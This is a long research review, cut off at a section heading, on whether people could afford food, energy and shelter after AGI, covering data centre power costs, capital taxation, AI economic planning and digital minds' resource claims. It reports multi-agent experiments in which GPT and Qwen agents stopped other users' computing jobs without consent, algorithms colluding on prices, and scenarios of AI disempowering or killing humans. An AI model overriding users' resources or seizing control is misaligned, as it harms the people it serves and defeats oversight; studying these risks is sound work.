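That seems to have happened in some places. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) for New Jersey's utility regulator, shows that the price per megawatt per day rose from $29 for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. It has since been between $325 and $333, and would have gone higher without a cap. BTW Media reports that the market's independent monitor attributes 46 per cent of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. High prices should bring in new power stations, but the last two auctions still fell short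 of the reserve that PJM wants. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, a lack of sites, equipment shortages and uncertainty about future demand.

Households can also end up paying for equipment that data centres need. In *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, Kantra describes a Cornell University study that linked $8.25 billion of grid spending in 2025 to the growth of data centres. The data centres paid 38 per cent of this, and other customers paid the rest. Utilities often divide such costs according to past electricity use, which is zero for a data centre that hasn't been built yet. The study also found that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 15 per cent in Virginia and 20 per cent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, but it found no clear rise in New York or New England, which have few data centres.

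Household electricity bills have risen mostly for reasons other than data centres. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimate that data centres caused about 4 per cent of the rise in household electricity prices between 2020 and 2025 in the areas they studied, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. A Columbia University review also gives more weight to ageing equipment, severe weather and fuel costs, according to T&D World's *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle*. Google's charitable arm helped fund that review.

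These findings are consistent if data centres lower prices while a grid has spare capacity and raise them once that capacity runs short. The price changes are still small compared with what people in rich countries earn. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled the effect of 371 data centre projects announced in Texas. By 2030, these would add 1.64 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Building gas power stations next to the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents.

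### The memory chip shortage

AI companies are also competing with phone buyers for memory chips. Their orders and long-term contracts take up about half of manufacturers' capacity, according to a forecast by the research firm IDC, reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682.

Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) explains that part of this rise comes from cheap phones disappearing. The price of any one model may therefore rise by less, but this hardly helps people who could only afford the cheap ones. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It expects total shipments to fall by 20 per cent in the Middle East and Africa in 2027, but by only 3 per cent in the United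 States. Another research firm, Counterpoint, predicts about half the worldwide fall that IDC does.

In February, IDC thought DRAM supply might improve from mid-2027, according to MacRumors' *DRAM Shortage Will Cause 'Seismic Shift' in Smartphone Market* (2026). IDC now expects no relief before the second half of 2028. Manufacturers plan to open new production lines that year, but IDC thinks they will supply AI companies first because those sales are more profitable.

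### From short shortages to lasting ones

The memory shortage is weak evidence of whether necessities will be expensive in the long run, because manufacturers can build more factories. Most of today's electricity shortages are also weak evidence, because they come from slow permits and a lack of equipment, and there is still plenty of sunlight and empty land. A lasting shortage would require demand to reach a limit that more building can't raise, and demand from today's machines is far below that.

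But temporary shortages could keep recurring while the number of machines grows quickly. If their demand for power doubled every year and a power station took three years to build, demand would grow eightfold before it opened. Utilities could build ahead of demand, but if the expected data centres were never built, the remaining customers would have to share the cost, as Watten told Fortune (2026). AGI could help by building power stations faster, but it could also speed up the construction of data centres.

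Even a brief food shortage can be deadly, because people can't put off eating the way they can put off replacing a phone. In Bangladesh in 1974, a few months of rising rice prices helped cause a famine.

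## Could savings or public payments replace wages?

People whose wages no longer cover food and shelter need another source of income. It might come from property they own, such as land or shares in the companies that run the machines. Otherwise they depend on a government or a donor to give them part of what other people's property earns.

### A small share of a very large economy

A household's income is its share of the economy's total income multiplied by that total. If output per head grows 1,000-fold and a household's share falls 100-fold, its income rises tenfold. A family whose investments pay $2,000 a year today would then receive $20,000, even if people with newer fortunes had become far richer.

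The family could buy more of anything that machines can make, but it might be able to afford less land. If every household spent the same fraction of its income on land, one whose share of total income had fallen 100-fold could rent only a hundredth as much land as before. A family that already owned its home would not have to compete for it. Someone with no assets would have no investment income, however much the economy grew.

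About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, according to the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* by Trammell and Patel (2025). They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If wages disappeared and everyone held the same mix of investments, income inequality would therefore rise to about 0.75. The highest figure recorded for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

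But people hold very different mixes of investments, and company shares, which automation would probably make more profitable, belong mostly to the rich.

| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock they own |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

The poorer half of the population holds about half its wealth in housing. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little value from automation, because they don't help anyone make robots. Buyers pay mostly for the building or for being near other people, rather than for the land itself. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Still, someone who owns a house outright has shelter, which is a basic need, whatever the house would sell for.

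### Why the gap could keep widening

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra equipment was of little use without extra workers to operate it, so as owners accumulated more, the return on it fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

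Small differences in saving would then have large effects. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20 per cent a year on it. One reinvests nearly all of its returns, while the other spends half. After 50 years the first family is almost 80 times richer than the second, although the second is 117 times richer than when it started. A family that kept spending more than its returns would eventually run out of wealth, and without wages it could not start saving again.

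Rich people can also buy investments that others can't. Large investors often buy into young companies while they are still private and growing fastest. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel think this share may keep growing, because more of a company's value now lies in secret technology that small investors cannot assess. AI could reverse the trend by making such companies easier to value.

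The same process could leave poor countries behind. For decades they have grown faster than rich ones, on average, by giving their underused workers modern equipment. This advantage disappears once machines need no workers. Minerals and oil would not make up for it soon, since the owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that workers' share of income would fall to zero, because investors keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and give them the return they want. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, the next machine has to earn more than 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. If it eventually earns less, perhaps because land runs short, owners' share of income might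 settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

Workers could live well on the remaining 20 or 30 per cent of a much larger economy. But this is true mainly while some work still requires people. Once AGI can do every job, machines supply labour too, and their owners collect the pay.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that inequality would soar under Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he cares more about how much each person has. He would happily be a thousand times richer and never age while other people owned galaxies. His main worry about inequality is that the very rich could buy political power and might use it to stop sharing. He also thinks Trammell and Patel's essay takes far too much for granted, above all that humans would still own the capital.

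### Would human owners keep their property?

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that humanity could enter the age of AI owning everything and lose most of it peacefully, and compares this to what happened to European aristocrats. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the land and much of the political power, and seemed well placed to buy the factories and railways. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

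Most of the growth in such a period comes from new kinds of business, so people who keep their old assets miss it. They can't just buy shares in every business, because the founders of the most successful new firms often need little outside money and keep most of the shares. Founders also understand their business better than the landlords and investors they deal with, which lets them keep more of the profit. If AI systems could own money, they might build up savings in the same way.

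Even small losses add up. If the original owners keep a fraction *k* of the economy's wealth each time new industries replace old ones, then after *n* rounds their share is

*k*^*n*.

If humans keep 99 per cent of their share of the economy in each round, that share halves after 69 rounds. If they keep only half, it falls below 1 per cent of its starting level after seven. But they could still get richer. If the economy grew tenfold in each round while their share halved, their wealth would rise fivefold. Beren accepts that nearly everyone might live far better than today while humanity's share of the economy approached zero.

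Owners could also keep their shares but lose control of their companies. Investors today rarely know enough to overrule a company's managers, and they would find it harder to overrule AI managers who worked faster and understood the business better. People might then legally own most of the economy but have little say over whether they received dividends.

However, owners have often kept their property after they stopped being useful. The Grosvenor family acquired the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia through a marriage in 1677, and it still owns much of both districts. Courts protect the savings of babies, retired people and patients with severe dementia without requiring them to work. Other owners have a reason to support this, because a court that confiscated property from useless people might later confiscate theirs. AI systems that relied on contracts might have the same reason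 to support it.

But the police officers, judges and voters who protected those owners were human, and most expected to grow old themselves. Mowshowitz adds that societies have often taken the property of a weak group while respecting everyone else's. AI systems could do the same to humans, even without suddenly seizing power.

### How much tax would it take?

Even if property were secure, people who own none would need payments from someone else. If output grew tenfold from today's $14,000 per person, giving everyone $50,000 a year at today's prices would take 36 per cent of it. If output grew 1,000-fold, it would take less than 0.4 per cent. Mowshowitz is therefore right that a very small tax would eventually be enough, if governments could collect it. The payments would be harder to fund if wages collapsed before output had grown much.

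Governments would also have to find something else to tax, since most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the problem into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the machines make, so governments can tax consumption.

A tax on consumption discourages saving less than a tax on investment income. Suppose $100 grows to $110 in a year. If a sales tax adds 50 per cent to every price, a saver can buy $67 worth of goods now or $73 worth next year, which is still 10 per cent more. If the government instead takes half of all investment income, the saver has $105 next year, only 5 per cent more. For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood would tax a robot's services when a household buys them but not when a factory does.

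They would also tax land, radio frequencies, orbital slots and other things in fixed supply. If natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of total income today, such a tax could raise no more than that. Trammell and Patel expect their share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. In that case, the tax would raise the most money when scarce land and energy were making necessities expensive.

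Trammell and Patel also want a steeply progressive tax on capital itself, to spread ownership as well as income. Albrecht objects that workers would pay for it. If savers insist on earning 5 per cent after tax and the government takes half of the return, a new factory has to earn 10 per cent before tax. Companies wouldn't build factories that would earn only 7 per cent, and workers with less equipment would produce and earn less. This is a good reason not to rush into such a tax while most people live on wages. The objection matters less once most people have other income, though the tax would still slow growth.

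### Taxing machines that consume nothing

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, the capital belongs to AI systems or to a few people who already have everything they want. These owners reinvest nearly all the income or spend it on projects that do nothing for other people, so a tax on human consumption can't reach it. The government therefore has to tax the capital directly, but the more it takes now, the less capital is left to grow and be taxed later.

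Write *K* for the capital and *G* for the factor by which it would grow in a year without tax, after the AI has spent what it wants on its own goals. If the government takes a fraction τ each year and gives it to people, then

people receive τ*GK*, and next year's capital is (1 − τ)*GK*.

Write β for how much people value satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction now. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the best tax rate is

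τ = 1 − β.

With β at 0.96, a common estimate, the government should take 4 per cent a year. The growth rate drops out of the formula because its two effects cancel out. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer in the future, so they will need the extra money less. If people tire of extra consumption more quickly than the formula assumes, the second effect is stronger and the rate is higher, at 11 per cent in one example.

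Suppose the capital is worth 100 and would grow by 20 per cent a year without tax. A 4 per cent tax raises 4.8 in the first year, and the capital still grows by 15 per cent. A 50 per cent tax raises 60 in the first year but shrinks the capital so fast that by the fifth year it raises less than the 4 per cent tax would.

The lower rate could leave people with too little at the start. If the capital were worth three years of today's world output, or $42,000 per person, a 4 per cent tax would pay each person about $2,000 in the first year and $34,000 twenty years later. The model has only one average human, so it doesn't account for people who could not survive on $2,000 until the payments grew. Governments might need to tax more heavily at first, or build up savings before wages fell.

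It may also be hard to make owners of capital pay. Trammell and Patel point out that investors can avoid a national tax by building their next factories abroad. An investor with equal holdings in two countries would take about a decade to have twice as much in the one with lower taxes if capital earns 5 per cent a year, but less than a year if it earns 100 per cent. Countries would therefore have to agree on a common tax, but any country that refused might attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others.

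A country with no valuable machines or resources would have little to tax, so its people would depend on payments from abroad. Countries that could tax machines might not share the money with foreigners.

### Cash, shares or land

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing the income by how much control over capital they give ordinary people. The table lists them from least control to most.

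| Scheme | What people get | What they have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of machines | The owners' goodwill |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | A government that can tax owners and wants to pay |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services paid for by the state's investments | A government that passes on the returns |
| Universal basic capital | Investments of their own | Courts and company managers |
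| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can shut down | Switches that nobody can disable |

Shares have an advantage over taxes when companies can move. A government that owns a tenth of a company receives a tenth of its dividends wherever the company goes. Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, while Norway uses the returns from its fund to pay for public services.

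People could also use a basic income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might hand out shares instead. Some people would save too little, a large fund may earn higher returns than small investors can, and widespread ownership protects everyone from a few owners with too much power. Kill switches would give people something like the power to strike, but Trammell and Ho acknowledge that switches able to shut down vital equipment would be very dangerous if implemented badly.

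Korinek and Stiglitz suggest protecting some scarce resources directly. Humans already own land and other things that machines will need. If the law barred people from selling these to AI systems, people could go on using them however high the price rose. They call this a kind of human "reservation". For energy, which people use up, they propose permanent rights to a regular supply, or an income that rises with the price of energy.

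Supporters of a ban on sales want it because many people would be tempted to sell. AI systems may be more patient than humans and may earn more from the same field, so they could offer a price that few people would refuse. Someone who sold and spent the money would then have neither the field nor an income.

Reserving energy for humans could still leave most of it for machines. If waste heat were capped at 1 watt per square metre, supplying ten billion people with energy at rich-country levels would take a fifth of the energy allowed. Reserving one kilowatt per person, to cover food made without farmland and a very frugal modern life, would take 2 per cent.

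Unlike fixed cash payments, rights to land and energy would protect people from price rises. If the price of electricity rose tenfold, a fixed payment would buy a tenth as much, while a right to one kilowatt would still provide one kilowatt. But a strict ban on selling these rights would stop people from making trades that would leave them much better off. A milder rule could let them rent out their share for a year at a time but not sell it. Each person's share would shrink if the human population grew, unless governments set aside more land and energy.

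### Would governments go on sharing?

All of these schemes except philanthropy need a state that will protect people who no longer work, pay taxes or fight in its wars. Some writers on AI fear that states will neglect such people. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the idea that governments with plenty of oil or minerals neglect their people because they don't need them.

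*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It claims that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them. Governments built schools and extended the vote in part to get skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to change course. Competition alone would push firms and governments to replace people, even if AI never tried to seize power.

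Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because companies stop producing what people need. A government that taxed even a small part of a very large economy could prevent absolute disempowerment but still leave people relatively disempowered.

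*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could instead cause enough unrest to disrupt chip production and data centre construction, though this would not necessarily leave people better fed.

Oil states offer some evidence, because they too get much of their money without taxing workers. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had a single ruler for decades. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle took the money.

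Eibl and Hertog think the difference lies in what the rulers feared. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced a left-wing movement trying to overthrow them, and they spent oil money on public services to win people over. Comparing countries around the world, the researchers estimate that oil states that faced an organised attempt to take over the central government later had more equal health care and schooling than they would have had otherwise, with secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher. Separatist movements had no such consistent effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil.

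The comparison rests on few countries, and uprisings don't happen at random. The benefits also appeared only where the movement was left-wing, and rulers used more repression as well as more welfare. But the study suggests that oil money doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Many older studies found that oil made health and education worse, but Eibl and Hertog point out that most of them compared oil states with other countries of the same income. Oil inflates a country's income, so this method makes its schools and hospitals look worse than a comparison with the same country without oil would.

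How much governments share also matters. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that passing on a large part of the oil money can prevent conflict, while passing on a small part can trigger it. It also finds that paying people directly prevents conflict better than giving the money to local governments. If this carries over to AI, a token basic income might not do much to prevent conflict.

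Trammell and Ho point out, more hopefully, that almost every developed country supports large groups whose work it doesn't value highly, including elderly and disabled people. But elderly people can vote, many have children who work, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day. Owners of machines would have no similar reason to expect to need a basic income one day.

The oil evidence also suggests that whether rulers share wealth may depend on people's ability to threaten them, which AGI could take away. Rulers with robot soldiers would not need to fear mutiny or mass protest. Trammell and Patel reply that people might keep some power through their ability to do damage. Jan Kulveit answers that a state running on machines has little to fear from a weapon that mainly kills humans, and that such threats would give it a reason to want fewer people around.

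Oman's left-wing movement had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the country's government still provides generous public services. Welfare programmes tend to last, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to organise around, so there is reason to set up public payments and spread ownership before people lose their bargaining power. But Oman's rulers still had to consider that a new movement might form, so the example can't show whether payments would last under rulers who had nothing to fear from their people.

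## How might AI that serves people share resources out?

A government that wanted everyone to have enough would still have to work out what to produce and who should get it. AI could help by planning the whole economy, by bargaining on behalf of individuals, or by managing a guaranteed share for each person. All three approaches depend on the AI following people's instructions, but they don't determine whose instructions it would follow.

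### Could an AI plan the economy?

Economists have argued for a century over whether a central planner could replace markets. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises argued that it couldn't, because if the state owns every mine and factory, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Suppose the state has to choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. Each option uses different amounts of steel, land and skilled work, and without prices the state can't add these up to see which costs more.

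The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find suitable prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and cutting the price of anything left over. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he called this trial-and-error method old-fashioned because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

The simplest version of such a plan looks like this. Suppose each unit of steel takes 0.2 units of electricity to make, and each unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel. If people want 100 units of electricity and 50 of steel for their own use, the planner has to solve

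electricity = 100 + 0.2 × steel,

steel = 50 + 0.1 × electricity.

The answer is about 112 units of electricity and 61 of steel. A national plan has far more equations, but *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) reports that an ordinary computer could easily plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. With general methods, the work grows roughly as the number of goods to the power 3.5, so a plan with a thousand times as many goods could take 30 billion times as much computing. Most goods need only a few inputs, which lets planners reduce this a great deal, and an economy with AGI would also have plenty of computers.

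But a planner can't learn by computing alone that people want 100 units of electricity and 50 of steel, or that one steelworks could manage with less power. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) thought this was the real difficulty. Much useful knowledge is local and soon out of date, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics leave it out because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing about the closure.

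### What AI could learn about people

Computers now record much of what Hayek thought nobody could collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the example of Walmart, whose head office knows what every shop has sold and decides what each should stock. They also model a head office with *N* branches, of which it can keep track of *K*. Write λ for how many times more productive a branch manager's effort becomes when head office coordinates it, and α for the fraction of the uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

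λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 branches and α at 0.2, a head office that can follow only ten of them would have to make local effort 12 times as productive. If AI let it follow all 100, 1.2 times as productive would be enough.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI can also bring knowledge to individuals. A café owner with a good AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and so would need a head office less.

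Both sides mainly discuss firms, which learn what people want largely by watching what they pay for. A planner that abolished prices would lose that evidence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI predicts people less well when their tastes are unusual. Watching people's choices has another weakness. An AI that recommends and persuades can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) points out.

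If the planner instead asks people what they need, they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose ten people need the same amount of energy, and the planner divides the supply in proportion to their claims. Someone who doubles their claim gets 18 per cent instead of 10. If everyone does the same, they each get 10 per cent again, but the planner no longer knows what anyone needs.

Economists would discourage people from lying about how much they value a resource by charging each person the value that others lose because of their claim. If three households value the last connection to a power line at $10, $7 and $3, the first should get it and pay $7, the value to the household that would otherwise have had it. None of them can then gain by lying about what the connection is worth to them. But this brings back prices, and a household with no money can't bid, however cold its house is. The planner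 would have to give people money to bid with, and the resulting system would be close to a market with a basic income.

A recent simulation seems to favour planning more strongly than this. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in invented economies of 150 industries. On a scale where lower is better, the planner scored 0.10 and the markets 0.27 and 0.31. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design helps the planner. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of the industries in the market had no firms, and the program assumed that the planner never violated anyone's rights. People who exaggerated their needs lost by it, but only because the program included penalties large enough to deter that particular lie.

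### Agents that shop and bargain

If people keep markets, AI agents could buy, sell and negotiate for them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect such agents to make it easier to find and compare offers, which could force sellers to compete harder. But nobody can write down everything they want, so an agent will sometimes choose badly.

Bad choices can also distort prices. If a million agents make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes roughly cancel out, but if the agents all run on the same model and overrate the same heater, its price rises and factories make more of it than people want. Sellers' agents can distort prices too. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and there is evidence that this happened at German petrol stations after 2017.

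Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers can't always tell which ones. In every stable outcome, the fast copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero, because prices no longer direct resources to the machines that serve people.

In a negotiation, much depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. A standard rule, from the mathematician John Nash, chooses the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Suppose two families can share 100 units of power if they agree. Without a deal, the first would have 40 units and the second none. If the first family gets *a*, the rule maximises

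(*a* − 40)(100 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 70. The families split the 60 units that the agreement creates equally, but the second still ends up with only 30, because it started with nothing. Even a perfectly fair negotiator would not make up for owning no property.

The second family could do better by ordering its agent to refuse anything below 50. The first family would then gain by accepting 50, since it would otherwise have 40. But if the first family has ordered its agent to refuse anything below 70, the talks fail and 60 units go to waste. People have always been able to hire stubborn negotiators, but they can set an AI's preferences much more exactly. Hadfield and Koh fear a race to the bottom in which everyone makes their agents stubborn and agreements become rarer.

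AI agents could also make agreement easier, because they can read each other's code. One program might cooperate only if the other's code shows that it will cooperate too, which makes cooperation possible even between agents that interact only once. Rivals in an arms race could use such programs to check each other's promises, as long as the code they inspect is the code that runs.

Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which some AI agents struck much better deals than others. If the best agents are expensive, rich people will tend to get better deals, both because they can afford to walk away and because they have better agents. A government could give everyone an equally good agent, but rich people could still more easily afford to walk away.

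### A guaranteed share for each person

A government could instead have an AI steward give everyone a share that doesn't depend on what they own or how well they bargain. The share could be cash, goods such as food and housing, or an equal allotment of something like energy that nobody may sell.

| What each person gets | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | People choose what to buy, so the steward needn't know what they want | Prices may rise faster than the payments |
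| Goods in kind | People get food and shelter whatever these cost | Some of the goods will be ones they don't want |
| Equal allotments that nobody can sell | Richer buyers can't take the share away | People can't exchange what they don't need |

Mises described how people would get round the second weakness. In his imaginary socialist state, each citizen receives coupons for particular goods. Beer drinkers then swap their soft drinks for teetotallers' beer, and both are better off. The swaps also show how much people value one good relative to another. If people trade one cigar for five cigarettes, officials who hand out three cigarettes in place of a cigar are giving the people who get cigarettes too little. A ban on swapping would keep the officials from finding this out.

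A steward could avoid this by letting people trade allotments with each other but not sell them to companies or AI systems, which could outbid everyone. It would also need to limit how much one person could collect, or a few people might end up with everyone's energy.

If everyone gets an equal share, nobody has a reason to exaggerate their needs. But a person who depends on a ventilator or lives somewhere very cold needs more energy than others. If the AI makes exceptions, it has to check who qualifies, and people again have a reason to exaggerate. A generous equal share would reduce the problem because fewer people would need an exception.

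Someone also has to decide what the steward should aim for. Fernández Salguero's simulation scores an economy on eleven things, including unmet basic needs, inequality, pollution and rights violations. An AI can calculate how a policy would affect each one, but not how much pollution is worth accepting to reduce inequality. A legislature could set the minimum share and the priorities, local councils could handle exceptions, and courts could hear complaints.

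Dividing authority this way is less efficient than giving it all to one steward, but safer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that central control of the economy can lead to central control of politics. A single steward could also cut off everyone's food with one mistake, or let whoever controlled it starve their opponents.

### Experiments with shared resources

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems divide scarce resources. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of AI agents shared resources such as a fishery, where the fish they left could breed. Most models available at the time overfished until the stock collapsed.

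*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used much newer models and tasks closer to real work. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users together wanted more of something than was available. The study compared a single AI coordinator serving all the users with a team of agents, one for each user, that could message each other. The table shows the results for one of the five models, Claude Opus 5.

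| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

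In the fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips together, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Larger teams often failed because most agents did nothing. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, the agent placing the order nearly always received the request, but often ordered before reading it.

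Simple rules helped a great deal. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73 per cent succeeded when the software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers just ran them again. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the team's success rate to 95 per cent, higher than the coordinator's.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total. An AI steward judged only by total output might therefore learn to take resources from some people to give to others.

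Agents can also waste a resource by making the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and chose where to send their requests. Each group could complete up to eight jobs. With no further help, groups using one GPT model completed 6.0 on average. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered this to 5.1, while giving each a different number raised it to 7.3. Both tests handed out the same numbers overall, so the gain came from members of each group acting differently. A country where everyone's agent ran on the same model might need a similar way to vary their choices.

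These experiments are weak evidence about far more capable systems. Better models may stop overlooking messages, but they may also get better at outwitting each other. The coordinator also had an easier job than a real planner would. The scenarios fixed the users' requests in advance, so nobody could exaggerate to get a larger share, and no agent owned anything or could refuse to take part.

### Fair shares for digital minds

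If some digital minds can be harmed or benefited, they, like people, may deserve a share of resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that such minds could get far more well-being than humans out of the same resources, because they might use less energy, think faster or feel more pleasure. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.

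An equal basic income would stop protecting humans if enough digital minds also had a claim to it. Under a waste-heat limit of 1 watt per square metre, ten billion people could have 51 kilowatts each. If ten trillion digital minds had an equal claim, each share would fall to about 51 watts, half of what a human body needs. Giving resources to whoever benefits most would be even worse for humans, because nearly everything would go to the minds that needed the fewest resources to run.

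Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise. Suppose digital minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to digital minds. Most humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as humans owning everything, because 0.01 per cent of a vast economy could still make them very rich.

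The compromise works only if the economy is vast. On an Earth limited to 510 terawatts, 0.01 per cent would give ten billion people about 5 watts each, and they would starve. For that percentage to let them live as people in rich countries do, the economy would have to produce a million terawatts, 50,000 times what the world uses now. That is still less than one part in 300 million of the Sun's output. If a Dyson swarm captured all of the Sun's light, the same percentage would give each person nearly 4 terawatts. Until industry moves into space, humans would need a guaranteed amount of energy instead of a tiny percentage.

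The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that people have reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own. Shulman and Bostrom reply that many moral views place great value on creating good new lives. And if only existing people mattered, nobody would have a duty to protect future generations from climate change.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the paper conflates the idea that a single digital mind might benefit more than a person from the same resources with the idea that many ordinary digital minds might outweigh a person only because they are numerous. The difference matters to anyone who doubts that many small claims on resources can add up to a reason to let someone starve.

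Other objections concern the interests of digital minds. Even 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output could run almost 400 billion billion digital minds at 100 watts each, so a strict utilitarian would see the humans' share as an enormous loss. Favouring humans over minds with equal or greater needs might also be prejudice, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether it would resemble racial supremacy. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a response to a related paper of theirs, calls some of their proposals too conservative and too closely modelled on humans.

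Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing each rule by asking whether people would accept it for humans in the same position. If parents could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably limit births or make parents set aside money for each child. By this test, similar limits on copying digital minds would not be prejudice. Societies also commonly protect groups that cost more to support, such as elderly and disabled people.

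To make the arrangement last, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want humans to keep their share. This may be the most troubling part, since many people would object to designing children to accept a social order. They answer that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and could choose ones that cause it no inner conflict. This wouldn't apply to a copy of a human brain, which would already have its own preferences.

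## Would AI that held the power leave humans enough?

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would guarantee humans a small share, but somebody has to enforce that guarantee. If AI systems took control, human courts and governments couldn't enforce it, so people would get whatever the AI chose to leave them.

Keeping everyone alive takes about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Some researchers think even an AI with mostly alien goals would probably spare that much, because it is so little. Others expect such an AI to kill everyone, without malice, because it would have no reason to spare even that.

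### The argument from cheapness

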